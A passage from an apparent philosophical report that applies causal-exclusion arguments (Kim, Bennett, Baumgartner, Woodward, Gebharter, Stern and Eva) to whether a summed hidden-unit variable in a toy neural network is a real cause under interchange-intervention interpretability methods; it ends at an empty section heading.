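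Marras and Yli-Vakkuri argue that the choice seems forced only because Kim relies on an unstated assumption. Distinctness is the claim that two *properties* differ, whereas exclusion concerns *events*. To connect the two, Kim must assume that whenever two properties differ, an object's having one is a different event from its having the other. In the network, more than one pair adds up to 3, which shows that "S is 3" and "the pair is (1, 2)" are different conditions. It does not show that two events took place on the run with input (1, 2, 5), rather than one event that met both conditions. They think the assumption could by itself rule out nonreductive physicalism, in which case Kim has begged the question.

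Their objection is a good one, but many nonreductive physicalists want an event not only to have a mental property but to have its effects *because* it has that property. Researchers who test S likewise want to know whether its value matters to the output. The exclusion argument can also be made about properties and values instead of events.

The philosopher Karen Bennett (2007), in *Exclusion Again*, presents the problem as a set of claims that cannot all be true, without assuming which one is false. A solution must show either that one of the claims is false or that they are compatible after all. Bennett herself rejects exclusion.

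### Whether S and the pair compete

Overdetermination normally involves two separate causal chains that meet at one effect. Kim says that mental causes don't fit this description, because they supervene on physical ones. He infers that the exception for overdetermination does not apply, so the mental cause is excluded. Bennett instead concludes from the same fact that two causes can be so closely related that both are sufficient for an effect without overdetermining it. If systematic overdetermination is hard to believe because two independent processes would have to coincide every time, S and the pair involve no such coincidence.

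Bennett acknowledges that saying they are closely related is not enough, so she offers a test, which she first proposed in *Why the exclusion problem seems intractable* (2003). Two causes overdetermine an effect only if each would have brought it about without the other. If either of two assassins had stayed at home, for example, the other would still have killed the victim. Both "if" claims, one for each cause, must also be more than vacuously true. Philosophers usually count an "if" claim about an impossible situation as vacuously true, whatever follows the "then".

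Small networks can illustrate the possible results. Each row of this table asks whether the output would stay the same if one cause occurred without the other, with the rest of the network held fixed:

| Candidate causes A and B | A without B | B without A |
|---|---|---|
| Two units that are both on, where either alone would switch the output on | Same output | Same output |
| h1 = 1 and h2 = 2 | Different output | Different output |
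| h1 = 1 and a disconnected unit that holds 3 | Same output | Different output |
| One event under two names | Impossible | Impossible |
| S = 3 and the pair (1, 2) | Same output | Impossible |

Only the two units in the top row overdetermine the output. For S and the pair, we can run half of the test by writing (2, 1) into the hidden units. This keeps S at 3 without the pair (1, 2), and the output is still 8. The other half would require the units to hold 1 and 2 while their sum was something other than 3, which is impossible. So by this test, S and the pair do not overdetermine the output, but that is because the pair cannot occur without S, not because we found that the output would change if it did.

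The half that can be run, changing the activations while S keeps its value, also answers one of Kim's arguments. In the 1998 book, Kim claims that if mental and physical causes overdetermined an action, the mental cause would still produce it without the physical one, which would violate closure. Block replies that without that particular physical cause, another might have realized the same mental property. For example, when (2, 1) replaces (1, 2), S keeps its value, the output stays at 8, and closure holds because the new activations are also sufficient for 8. Kim stipulates that no other realizer was available on the occasion, but Block thinks Kim needs a reason to suppose this.

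Bennett's argument also covers cases where the physical state could occur without the mental one. Philosophers of mind conventionally use the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, as a stand-in for whatever physical state realizes pain. C-fibres in a dish could fire without pain, but their firing would not make a hand jerk back from a stove. The firing needs the same surroundings to realize pain as it does to move the hand. We can imitate this case by redefining S as the sum that the network *uses*, so that it depends on the connections as well as the activations. If we then cut the connection from h2 to the output, the hidden units still hold 1 and 2 but no longer realize S = 3, and the output falls to 6. The situation described in the second half of the test is now possible, but the output changes in it, so there is still no overdetermination.

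Bennett argues that dualists cannot use this defence, because they believe that only a law of nature links pain to the brain. A small breach of that law could remove the pain without changing any physical event, so the hand would still jerk back. S would be in a similar position if it were the value of a separate unit that copied the sum of h1 and h2, since an experimenter could overwrite the copy without changing h1 or h2. But S, as we originally defined it, is the sum itself, so an experimenter cannot separate it from the activations by cutting a connection.

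*Overdetermination, Causal Exclusion, and the Insufficiency of Mental Causation* (2024) objects that Bennett's solution to the exclusion problem assumes that a mental cause is sufficient for its physical effect, which a plausible form of physicalism cannot establish. We can establish the corresponding claim for the toy network by trying all four pairs that add up to 3, since each gives an output of 8 when h3 is 5. The objection is stronger for a language-model variable that passes most but not all interchange interventions.

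Bernstein, in *Overdetermination Underdetermined*, distinguishes a technical sense of "overdetermination", which covers any case with more than one sufficient cause, from a pejorative sense, which implies that something is wrong. S and the pair may differ from two assassins and still overdetermine their effect in the technical sense. Bernstein also thinks it important to account for what each cause contributes, and it is hard to see what S contributes beyond what the pair does, since we cannot remove S and measure the difference.

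Her discussion is limited to theories on which causes transfer something like energy to their effects. Her demand is most natural on those theories, because each cause should then have its own share to transfer. Jessica Wilson's work on emergence suggests one way to meet her demand. If the higher-level property literally shares its causal powers with its base, there is only one set of powers, so the effect is not produced twice. In the network, the power to give 8 when h3 is 5 would belong both to S's being 3 and to the pair. Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, compares this solution with a related one and argues that its advantages come with greater drawbacks than they seem to.

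Bennett's test therefore removes one reason to deny that S is a cause, but gives no reason to believe that it is one. She says the same of mental causes, since one can solve the exclusion problem without explaining how the mental causes anything. She also accepts that a physicalist cannot regard mental causes as *independent* of physical ones. Likewise, only someone who says that S affects the output through the activations, and never in addition to them, can use her defence.

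### Whether the activations are excluded too

Several critics, including Bontly (2002) in *The Supervenience Argument Generalizes*, object that Kim's argument proves too much, because if it works for psychology, it also works for every other science above basic physics.

The exclusion argument also applies to the activations in a neural network. A computer stores an activation as a string of bits and each bit as a physical state, such as the voltage in a memory cell. A cell counts as holding a 1 for any voltage within a certain range, and different number formats use different strings for the same number. So h1's being 1 supervenes on the voltages, and many patterns of voltage can realize it. If the hardware is working, the voltages are also sufficient for the physical state that stores the output. We can therefore repeat the argument with the activations in place of S and the voltages in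 place of the activations. Its conclusion is then that the activations do no causal work.

The voltages more plausibly satisfy closure than the activations do, because they are part of the physical system in which a stray cosmic ray can change the output. But the voltages supervene on the states of electrons and atoms. Someone who uses Kim's argument to show that the activations are the real causes, and S is not, has to explain why the same argument doesn't also rule out the activations.

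Block describes this result as causal powers "draining away". His own example runs from a person's pain down through neural, biochemical and atomic properties to elementary particles. If there are fundamental particles, no property above their level causes anything. If matter instead has no bottom level and has different properties at every depth, each level loses its causal powers to the one below, and there seems to be no causation at all.

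Block thinks physics has not settled whether there is a bottom level, but he has no doubt that some things cause others. He imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that nobody can be sure cancer ever causes death until physicists settle the matter. We would reject this defence, and Block thinks we should therefore reject the exclusion principle on which it depends. His argument about a bottomless world is speculative, but the argument about software doesn't depend on it. Causal power can drain from activations to voltages if there is just one level below the activations, and engineers know that this level exists.

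### Kim's distinction between levels and orders

Kim replies that his critics have confused two hierarchies, which he calls levels and orders. Levels are a hierarchy of size, in which people are made of cells, cells of molecules, and molecules of atoms. Orders are a hierarchy of properties that belong to the *same* object. For example, Socrates' goodness supervenes on his honesty, generosity, courage and wisdom, all of which are properties of Socrates.

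Kim holds that mental properties are second-order properties, which means that having one consists in having some other property that meets a certain condition. Gozzano (2008), in *Levels, orders and the causal status of mental properties*, explains this with Kim's example of primary colours. Something can have a primary colour by being red, and red gains no extra causal powers from being a primary colour. S is similar, because it is 3 whenever the hidden units have any pair of values that adds up to 3, and on any given run that pair seems to supply all the causal powers.

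Kim holds that supervenience relates properties of a single object, so exclusion works between orders of properties, not between levels of objects. A large object can have causal powers that its parts lack. Kim uses "micro-based" for properties such as having parts of certain kinds in a certain arrangement. These properties belong to the whole object and not to its parts, so the parts cannot take over the whole's causal powers.

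This part of the reply works for a computer. A chip's causal powers do not drain into its individual memory cells. No single cell can produce an output of 8, but the whole chip can, because its cells are in the right states and correctly connected.

However, Kim's distinction between levels and orders gives no reason to exempt the activations from exclusion while applying it to S. Storing the value 1 for h1 and having a certain pattern of voltages are both properties of the chip. By Kim's definition, they are therefore at the same level and differ only in order, and he says that exclusion applies in such cases. The same is true of S and the pair of activations, since both are properties of the network's hidden layer.

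Gozzano objects to the distinction itself. A person feels pain, but the C-fibres that fire are only parts of that person. If supervenience never crosses levels, the person's pain does not supervene on the firing and could in principle vary while the firing stayed the same, which is implausible. If it does cross levels, Kim can no longer use the distinction to confine his argument to the mind.

Block reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He grants that Kim may have stopped causal powers from draining out of people and into their particles, but says they can still drain from a person's mental properties to their neural properties, and from there to their biochemical properties. Kim concedes in the 1998 book that the problem of exclusion within a level remains. As Block understands him, Kim's solution is that the micro-based properties further down are *identical* with arrangements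 of smaller things, as water is said to be H2O. A property cannot lose its causal powers to itself, so the draining stops at the first identity.

To apply this to software, Kim would have to identify h1's being 1 with a pattern of voltages. Multiple realization is an obstacle, because many patterns can store the same number. Kim usually responds by dividing the higher-level property into several. If Martians feel pain through a different mechanism from humans, human pain and Martian pain are two properties, each identical with its own physical base. Similarly, holding the number 1 in a particular format on a particular type of chip would be one property, and each alternative would be another. The simple rule that the output is h1 + h2 + h3 would be replaced by a long list of rules about particular machines.

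Block asks what justifies the division. Diamond and glass have different molecular structures, yet rigid bodies made of either obey the same law of conservation of angular momentum, and their rigidity seems to have the same effects. Software strengthens his case, since engineers build different chips to give the same results when running the same program, apart from small rounding differences. A rule about activations lets us predict the output without knowing which chip runs the program.

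Kim can keep the activations as causes by dividing them in this way, but we can then divide S by the same method. S being 3 with activations (1, 2) would be one property, and S being 3 with activations (0, 3) would be another. Each would be identical to its own pair of activations, and each would be a cause. The program stores h1 as a separate number and never stores S, which a defender of the activations might cite as a reason to treat the two differently, but none of Kim's premises is about what a program stores.

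## The exclusion argument restated in terms of interventions

Interventionism seems to offer a way past Kim's argument. If S counts as a cause because manipulating it would change the output, we don't need to decide what S and the pair (h1, h2) each contribute to that output. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober defended mental causation in this way in 2007. Michael Baumgartner replied that interventionism, as James Woodward first defined it, implies that S is not a cause, because its definitions make it impossible to intervene on S.

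### Woodward's definitions

Woodward set out the theory in *Making Things Happen* (2003), where he defines causes relative to a chosen set of variables. X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while we hold every other variable in the set fixed. X is a contributing cause of Y if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y, and some intervention on X would change Y while we hold fixed every variable outside the chain.

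In the toy network, h1 is a direct cause of the output, because overwriting it while h2 and h3 keep their values changes the output. The input x is a contributing cause, through h1, but not a direct one, because changing x while h1 stays fixed makes no difference to the output.

Woodward then defines an intervention. Let I be whatever the experimenter uses to change X, such as a piece of code that overwrites an activation. To count as an intervention variable for X with respect to Y, it must meet four conditions:

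- **Cause:** I causes X.
- **Switch:** for some values of I, X depends only on I and no longer on its usual causes.
- **Route:** I affects Y only through X. It must not act on Y directly, or alter any cause of Y distinct from X, except for variables on the route from I through X to Y.
- **Independence:** I is statistically independent of every cause of Y that reaches Y by a route avoiding X.

Code that overwrites h1 with 4 can meet all four conditions for testing whether h1 causes the output. If a bug made the code also overwrite h3, the code would break the route condition, because part of the change in the output would come through h3. Philosophers call such a manipulation fat-handed. Running the code only on inputs where z was 9 would break the independence condition, and a high output might then be due to z.

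The two definitions depend on each other, since we cannot tell whether something is an intervention on X without knowing what else causes Y. Woodward accepts this. He wants to explain how causation and intervention are connected, and does not claim to define causation in non-causal terms. So we cannot tell whether overwriting h1 and h2 is an intervention on S until we have decided whether the pair is a separate cause of the output.

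### Baumgartner's argument

Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism* (2009), starts from three premises. Woodward's definitions are correct, a mental property supervenes on a physical one without being identical to it, and the physical property is a cause of some physical effect. His 2010 paper, *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, sets out the reasoning in numbered steps. With S, the pair and the output in place of his variables, it goes as follows:

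1. If S is a cause of the output, something could change S while being statistically independent of every cause of the output that is not on a path from S.
2. S supervenes on the pair and is not identical to it. Supervenience is not a causal relation, so neither one causes the other.
3. The pair is a cause of the output.
4. The pair therefore reaches the output by a route that does not include S.
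5. Anything that counted as an intervention on S would have to be independent of the pair.
6. S cannot change unless the pair changes, so no such intervention is possible, and S is not a cause of the output.

S also fails the requirement to hold other variables fixed, because nobody can set S to 6 while the hidden units hold 1 and 2. Leaving the pair out of the set of variables, as the five-variable model does, does not solve this problem, because Woodward's definition of an intervention is not relative to a set. An intervention on S must be independent of *every* cause of the output that bypasses S, including those that the high-level model omits.

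Baumgartner's argument assumes less than Kim's. It requires only that the pair be a cause of the output, not a sufficient cause, so the possibility that a stray cosmic ray could also change the output doesn't affect it. It also doesn't depend on whether S would be a sufficient cause. The argument therefore also applies to variables that pass most but not all interchange interventions, whereas Kim's weaker form of exclusion does not.

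The restated argument also needs no ban on overdetermination. Baumgartner describes a neuron A that makes neurons B and C fire, either of which is enough to make a fourth neuron, D, fire. If an experimenter keeps C silent and switches B on and off, D will follow. The same works for C, so both are causes of D on Woodward's definitions, even though they overdetermine its firing whenever A fires. But the experimenter has to silence one neuron to test the other. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) discusses the resulting difficulty in interpretability, where researchers who intervene on one variable at a time may miss causes that a network encodes redundantly.

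S and the pair differ from B and C because we cannot vary S while holding the pair fixed. This counted in favour of S in Bennett's test for overdetermination, but in Baumgartner's argument it rules S out as a cause.

Woodward's wording leaves unclear what follows when an intervention is impossible. If "X causes Y" meant only that Y would change if someone intervened on X, an impossible intervention would make the claim trivially true. As Baumgartner points out, the first human step on the Moon would then be a cause of Neil Armstrong's step from the lunar module, although these are the same event. He therefore holds that X causes Y only if an intervention on X is possible. In 2008 Woodward suggested instead that a causal claim is ill-defined if the interventions associated with it are impossible. On that view, the argument would not show that S is inert, but researchers still could not truly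 say that S is a cause.

Baumgartner does not believe that all supervening properties are inert. He thinks scientists should find out what causes what, and definitions should not settle it in advance. He therefore takes his argument as a reason to reject one of its premises, and concludes that either Woodward's definitions are too strict or supervening properties reduce to their realizers.

### What a patch changes

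Baumgartner writes about minds and brains, and no published work appears to apply his argument, or Kim's, to patching, so the application here is this report's own. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) comes closest. It considers whether the low-level activity of a computer's chips or the high-level video-player program causes a video to play. It argues that the exclusion problem arises in any system with levels of abstraction, because supervenience is just functional dependence, and that the only empirical question is whether the higher-level dependence holds. By this standard S already qualifies as a cause, since S and h3 together determine the output. But this assumes that causation is nothing more than functional dependence, which Kim would deny.

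Two other works each address one half of the problem. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents Woodward's interventionism as a way to study causal mechanisms in neural networks. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) uses Kim's exclusion argument in a debate about machine sentience.

When an experimenter patches the pair (5, 1) into a run on (1, 2, 4), they directly change only h1 and h2. S goes from 3 to 6 because h1 and h2 now hold 5 and 1, and the alignment map lets the experimenter redescribe the operation as "set S to 6". The Stanford AI Lab uses a similar addition example, in which the researcher swaps the neural state L3 and draws a conclusion about the high-level variable S1.

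This table compares two manipulations of the toy network against Woodward's conditions:

| Condition | Overwriting h1, to test h1 | Overwriting h1 and h2, to test S |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Met | Met, if fixing S's value by fixing the pair counts as causing it |
| Switch | Met: h1 no longer depends on x | Met: S no longer depends on x and y |
| Route | Met: the change reaches the output through h1 | Not met: the pair is a distinct cause of the output |
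| Independence | Met, if the choice of value does not depend on the other inputs | Not met: the pair changes whenever S does |

Interchange interventions can succeed despite this failure because causal abstraction requires only that the network and the high-level model behave alike after matching interventions. In the high-level model, S is a separate variable with no underlying activations, so setting it violates none of Woodward's conditions. But this matching behavior does not make the operation on the network an intervention on S.

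Some fat-handedness in patching comes from poor technique. For example, copying all three hidden units from the source also changes h3, which can be avoided by patching only h1 and h2. But even a distributed interchange intervention, which can change the sum of h1 and h2 while preserving their difference, has to change the pair along with S. No better technique could prevent this, since S is a function of the pair.

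Baetu's *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice* describes Baumgartner's challenge as a confounding problem. When a manipulation changes more than one variable, a variable other than the target may have caused the difference in outcome. Patching has this problem in an extreme form, because every patch would give the same result whether only the pair causes the output or both the pair and S do. Even all million interchange interventions on the toy network would not distinguish these two hypotheses. Baumgartner makes the same point about supervening properties in general, and he holds that the problem would remain even if we relaxed the definitions to let the realizer vary, as Woodward later did.

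Baumgartner notes that his argument may leave room for one mental property to cause another, as long as the first property's realizer does not count as a cause of the second property. This matters for interpretability because the output that researchers measure is often a high-level variable too, such as the label with the highest score. In the network with two output units, for example, perhaps S causes their total T, while h1 and h2 cause only the individual values o1 and o2.

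Woodward's definitions close this gap for the network. Relative to the variables h1, h2, h3 and T, h1 is a direct cause of T because overwriting it while h2 and h3 stay fixed changes T. The same is true of h2. The pair therefore causes T, and Baumgartner's argument applies to S and T just as it did to S and a single output.

Giving up on S and claiming only that the activations are causes would not help. Overwriting h1 also changes the voltages that store it, so by the same reasoning patching is not an intervention on h1 either. This undermines the premise that the pair causes the output, at least for anyone who keeps Woodward's 2003 definitions. But it does not support the claim that S is a cause, because S supervenes on the voltages too.

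### Gebharter's argument from probabilities

Alexander Gebharter's *Causal Exclusion and Causal Bayes Nets* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on manipulation. It reconstructs the exclusion argument using causal Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to their direct effects, combined with probabilities for the variables' values. They are not neural networks.

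The arrows have to fit the probabilities in two ways. Under the causal Markov condition, once we know the values of a variable's direct causes, only its effects can give us more information about it. *Antireductionist Interventionism* (Stern and Eva 2020) gives the example of ice cream and suntan lotion sales, which rise and fall together. If the weather is their common cause, then once we know the weather, knowing the sales of one gives us no more information about the sales of the other. The causal minimality condition requires that deleting any arrow from the diagram would violate the Markov condition.

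To test an arrow from X to Y, Gebharter holds Y's other direct causes at given values and asks whether X still carries information about Y. If it never does, he calls the arrow unproductive. Suppose we draw arrows to the toy network's output from the pair, from S and from h3. If we know that the pair is (1, 2) and h3 is 5, we know that the output is 8, and learning that S is 3 adds nothing. The same holds for every other combination of values, so the arrow from S is unproductive and we must remove it to satisfy minimality.

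The result holds even if the network is not deterministic. Gebharter's companion paper, *Causal exclusion without physical completeness and no overdetermination* (2017), shows that the physical cause need not be sufficient for its effect. If we added random noise to the output unit, the pair would no longer determine the output, but it would still determine S, so learning S could not improve a prediction made from the pair.

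The companion paper also drops the premise against overdetermination. Anyone who thinks effects can have redundant causes may refuse to delete the arrow from S, but the arrow still adds no information beyond what the pair carries. Gebharter says a mental property in this position would be "necessarily an inefficacious cause", and that epiphenomenalists could happily accept this kind of mental causation.

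No supervening variable could pass this test. When the pair is (1, 2), S must be 3, so we can't compare that value with another to see whether S makes a difference. Gebharter's definition of independence counts a combination with zero probability as a case of independence. So S fails because there is nothing to compare, not because two values of S were found to give the same output.

The argument also treats supervenience formally as if it were causation. The ordinary Markov condition explains correlations only by causal links, so applying it to S and the pair would wrongly imply that one causes the other or that a common cause explains their correlation. Gebharter therefore represents supervenience with an arrow from the pair to S that behaves formally like a causal arrow. He stays neutral on whether supervenience *is* a kind of causation, and concedes that his treatment is open to debate.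 Stern and Eva accept it for the sake of argument, partly because a supervenience base screens off what depends on it much as a common cause does. *Interventionism and Supervenience*, however, calls it "deeply problematic" to bring supervenience relations into the interventionist framework.

Minimality is harder to justify here than in ordinary causal models. Stern and Eva explain that interventionists are usually committed to it when every combination of the variables' values has some chance of occurring. The 100 possible pairs and 19 possible sums make 1,900 combinations, but only 100 of them can occur, so minimality has to be plausible on its own. Gebharter defends it on the methodological ground that we should posit only causal relations that make some difference to the probabilities.

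Even if we grant minimality, the probabilities do not determine which arrow to remove from the toy network. Once we know that S is 3 and h3 is 5, learning that the pair is (1, 2) tells us nothing more about the output either, because every other pair with the same sum would also give 8. We could delete the arrow from the pair to the output and keep the one from S, and the diagram would still satisfy both conditions. Gebharter's argument removes the arrow from S because it assumes that the pair has its own arrow to the output. In the companion paper, he defends a premise of this kind: if a mental property causes a physical effect, its physical realizer does too.

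In the network, the wiring supports the premise because the output unit receives h1 and h2 but never S. But someone who knew only the probabilities could not infer this fact about the mechanism. The choice between arrows also arises only for variables that pass every interchange intervention. If a variable in a language model passes most but not all of them, its realizers do not all have the same effect, so the activations still help to predict the output when the variable's value is known, and only the high-level arrow is unproductive.

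Finally, the argument rests on the assumption that a missing arrow in one suitable diagram shows that there is no causal relation in the world. Stern and Eva reject this assumption. *Bayesian Networks and Causal Ecumenism* (2023) also argues against Gebharter's conclusion and defends the view that one event can have causes at several levels of detail.

### Reading patches as evidence of what makes up what

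If patching does not show that S is a cause, it may still show something else about S. In *Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms* (2015), Felipe Romero argues that fat-handed manipulations across levels reveal constitution, the relation between a whole and what makes it up, and are not evidence of causation between levels. When an experimenter changes part of a mechanism and the whole changes too, the part need not have caused that change, because it may partly constitute the whole.

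In the toy network, this view separates two relations in a patch. Setting the hidden units to 5 and 1 makes S equal 6, which does not require a causal process running from the units to their sum. But the change in the output is an ordinary effect of the activations, produced through the connections from h1 and h2.

On this view, interchange intervention accuracy is also evidence about which units make up a high-level variable. Patching the pair scores far higher than patching h1 alone, which is evidence that both units together make up the intermediate sum in the network's computation. Researchers often describe their results in similar terms. In its addition example, the Stanford AI Lab treats a successful swap as evidence that the variable S1 is located at L3 in the network.

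However, patching cannot test constitution alone. A disconnected unit that holds x + y carries the sum at least as well as the pair does, but patching it leaves the output unchanged. To count the pair as constituting the sum and exclude the disconnected unit, researchers need to know which activations affect the output, so the constitutive reading relies on causal claims about activations.

Romero's view also leaves open whether one higher-level variable can cause another. In the five-variable model, S and the output belong to the same description, so a defender of S could agree that the pair constitutes S and still hold that S causes the output. Baumgartner's argument would count against this claim too, because any manipulation of S would also change the pair.

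## The reply that realizers should not be held fixed

Baumgartner's argument depends on the rule that nothing counts as an intervention on S if it also changes the pair (h1, h2). Shapiro and Sober reject this rule. In their 2007 paper, they argue that it is incoherent to ask what would happen if a supervening property changed while its realizer stayed the same. That would be like changing the total of a bill without changing any item on it. If nobody can run this test, it cannot show that S is not a cause.

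They instead want a test that experimenters can run. Baumgartner's *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* (2013) describes the version in Shapiro's later work. The experimenter holds fixed all the common causes of the mental variable and the physical effect, intervenes on the mental variable, and checks whether the effect changes. If it does, that is evidence of mental causation.

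Suppose we add a hidden unit h4 to the toy network that holds x + y but has no connection to the output. On the input (1, 2, 5), overwriting h4 leaves the output at 8, whereas setting h1 to 4 and h2 to 2 raises S to 6 and the output to 11. S therefore passes a test that h4 fails, even though h4 holds the same sum.

Defenders of Kim can accept this result and deny that it helps S. They can rely on a principle that Baltimore (2010) identifies in *Defending the piggyback principle against Shapiro and Sober's empirical approach*. It says that if a supervening property adds nothing to its base's power to produce an effect, it does not cause that effect, unless it is identical with the base. The pair (4, 2) is enough to raise the output, so by this principle the experiment does not show that S is a cause. Shapiro and Sober are right that nobody can hold the pair fixed while changing S. But that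 might only mean that we cannot get the evidence we need. Shapiro and Sober also need a reason to think that an experiment that lets the pair vary is sound.

### Woodward's revised definitions

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, offers such a reason, arguing that exclusion arguments make mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. He keeps the first two conditions in his definition of an intervention, that I causes X and that I overrides X's usual causes. He weakens the other two by adding an exception for realizers. In the version that Baumgartner sets out, they become:

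- **Route:** every causal path from I to Y goes through X, or through a variable that stands in a relation of supervenience or definition to X.
- **Independence:** I is statistically independent of every cause of Y, except causes on a path through X or through a variable that stands in such a relation to X.

The definition of a cause needs the same exception, because the original requires experimenters to hold fixed all other variables in the chosen set. Woodward indicates the change without writing out the new definition, so the wording here is Baumgartner's reconstruction. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probabilities of its values while every other variable in the set stays fixed, except those related to X or Y by supervenience or definition. X is a contributing cause of Y if a chain of direct causes leads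 from X to Y and some intervention on X would change Y. In this second test, experimenters need not hold fixed the variables on the chain, or those on a path to Y from a variable related to X or Y by supervenience or definition.

Woodward supports the exception with an example from Spirtes and Scheines that closely resembles S. Total cholesterol is the sum of low-density cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and high-density cholesterol, which prevents it. It would be a mistake to study how total cholesterol affects the heart by trying to vary the total while keeping both components fixed. Woodward also argues from scientific practice that a researcher testing whether a drug cures a disease can't give patients the drug while holding its chemistry fixed, and no sensible researcher would conclude from this that taking the drug makes no difference.

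*Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (Woodward 2022) restates the position for systems with variables at several levels. An intervention on a high-level variable also changes its realizer to one consistent with the new high-level value. Woodward argues that we should not treat the realizer as a potential confounder, and that requiring it to stay fixed would make every high-level variable causally inert within interventionism.

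### Interchange interventions under the new definitions

Patching (5, 1) into the base (1, 2, 4) raises S from 3 to 6 and the output from 7 to 10. The patch meets the first two conditions, as it did under the original definitions. The change reaches the output only through h1 and h2, which the revised route condition allows because they are S's realizer. If the experimenter pairs every base with every source, the patched values are also statistically independent of h3, the other cause of the output. Since h3 stays at 4, S meets the revised definition of a direct cause.

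The conditions still rule out careless experiments, such as copying all three hidden units, which is fat-handed because h3 is not part of S's realizer. They also do not make h4 a cause, since overwriting it changes nothing downstream.

However, the revised definitions count as causes some variables that fail the test of interchange interventions. One is the parity of S. Patching (5, 1) over (1, 2) changes the sum from odd to even and the output from 7 to 10. The definitions require only that *some* intervention changes the output, so parity counts as a cause, even though a model with "odd" and "even" in place of the sum is not an abstraction of the network. The total h1 + h4 also counts, because overwriting h1 changes both the total and the output, although h4 contributes nothing.

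The second example is a small version of a problem that Blanchard (2023), in *The causal efficacy of composites*, raises for objects and their parts. If interventions on an object must leave its parts unchanged, Baumgartner's reasoning excludes the object as a cause. Firing a gun, for example, would not kill anyone, because the gun's particles would cause the death by themselves. If interventions may change the parts, the object can count as having causal abilities that only some of its parts have. Blanchard thinks Woodward's account avoids the first result but leads to the second, and he regards the dilemma as an open problem for interventionism.

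Kroedel (2019), in *Mental Causation by Causal Modelling*, faces a related difficulty. Suppose someone holds an aluminium ladder against a power line and is electrocuted. The microscopic states that make the ladder opaque overlap with those that make it conduct electricity, so a simple difference-making theory of causation implies that its opacity caused the electrocution. Kroedel finds problems with conditions on causation that would avoid this result. He uses causal models to separate higher-level causes that help explain an effect from those, like opacity here, that do not.

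Researchers who rely on Woodward's revision therefore need a further condition to distinguish S from its parity. The usual candidate is that the effect should be the same whichever realizer a high-level value has. Interchange intervention accuracy already measures something close to this, so passing the interchange test is a stronger result than satisfying the revised definitions.

### Models that leave the realizer out

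Another way to defend S is to avoid putting it in the same causal model as the pair. Woodward suggests that a set of variables is suitable for causal analysis only if interventions could set them to any combination of their values, a condition he calls independent fixability. The five-variable model meets this condition, but a set that contains both S and the pair does not. Markus Eronen proposed the same defense of mental causes in 2012, although he derived the restriction from the causal Markov condition.

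This does not help under the original definition of an intervention, because that definition also covers causes outside the model. Baumgartner argues that interventionists cannot simply limit the definition to variables in the model, because the narrower definition cannot distinguish causes from correlations due to a common cause. To illustrate, suppose an experimenter writes 18 into h4 whenever z is 9, and 0 whenever z is 0. The output will tend to be higher when h4 is 18. If the model omitted z and h3, the confounding would be hidden and h4 would count as a cause.

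Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, also requires that interventions could set the variables in a model independently. But he assumes that every causal model is *veridical*, meaning that everything it implies about what would happen is true. This assumption seems to rule out the h4 example, because a model in which the output depends on h4 would imply something false about what happens when h4 alone changes. The five-variable model implies nothing false of this kind about S.

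Weslake restates exclusion as the claim that if one causal model completely explains an event, no other model with distinct variables explains it. For the toy network, this would mean that the five-variable model cannot also explain why the output is 8, because the activations completely explain it. Weslake argues that the best formulation of interventionism implies that exclusion is false. On his reading, X is a cause of Y if at least one model represents it as such a cause, and a model that cites S can be true alongside one that cites the activations.

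He adds that both sides of the debate have taken for granted a principle about how physical and mental properties are related, which he calls subvenience sufficiency. Interventionists can still answer a version of the exclusion argument that doesn't use this principle, but he thinks their answer exposes a limitation in interventionism. This limitation seems less pressing for S than for mental states, since h1 and h2 determine the sum on their own.

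Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, show why choosing suitable models is not enough. Suppose that S is a cause of the output in a suitable model that omits the pair. Replacing S with the pair gives an equally suitable model in which the pair is a cause of the output. We can show by the same method that any intervention on S also causes the pair to change. The intervention therefore reaches the output by two routes, one through S and one through the pair, even though no model contains both S and the pair. To block this argument, a defender of S also has to adopt Woodward's exception for realizers, or something like it.

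### Stern and Eva's answer to Gebharter

Gebharter does put S and the pair in one diagram in a separate argument from probabilities, and deletes the arrow from S because S adds no information once we know the pair. Stern and Eva accept such diagrams but object to what Gebharter infers from them. They redefine an arrow from X to Y to mean that either X directly causes Y or Y supervenes on X. This lets them apply the Markov and minimality conditions to variables at several levels. For example, a surface's subatomic structure fixes both its colour and its electrical conductivity. Once we know the structure in enough detail, the colour adds no information about the conductivity, just as if the structure were an ordinary common cause.

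The conditions do not show whether an arrow represents causation or supervenience. To decide which, Stern and Eva rely on the idea that a cause and its effect are distinct in space and time and that experimenters can manipulate them separately. S and the pair are not separate in this way, so the arrow between them represents supervenience. The arrows from hidden units to the output represent causation.

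This framework gives Gebharter his diagram, in which S has no arrow to the output. Whether it follows that S is not a cause depends on a further principle. Weslake says that Stern and Eva distinguish a weak causation principle from a strict one, and that his version of interventionism adopts the weak one, on which X is a cause of Y if at least one suitable model represents it as one. S meets this condition in a diagram containing only S, h3 and the output, because S carries information about the output that h3 does not supply. When h3 is 5, the output is 8 if S is 3 and 11 if S is 6. The Markov condition therefore requires an arrow between S and the output. The arrow must run from S because S comes first, and minimality gives no reason to delete it.

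Gebharter could object that the diagram should include the pair. Leaving out the weather makes ice cream sales look like a cause of suntan lotion sales, and perhaps leaving out the pair makes S look like a cause in the same way. Stern and Eva identify the choice of suitable variables as one of the contentious premises in his argument. But a shop could give away ice cream without changing the weather, and lotion sales would stay the same, which would show that ice cream sales are not the cause. Nobody can change S without changing the pair, so no experiment could show in this way that S is not a cause. This won't reassure those who already think of the pair as a confounder, because what troubles them is that S can't be changed separately. Stern and Eva's answer still shows that Gebharter's conclusion depends on more than the probabilities.

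### Whether supervenience belongs in these models

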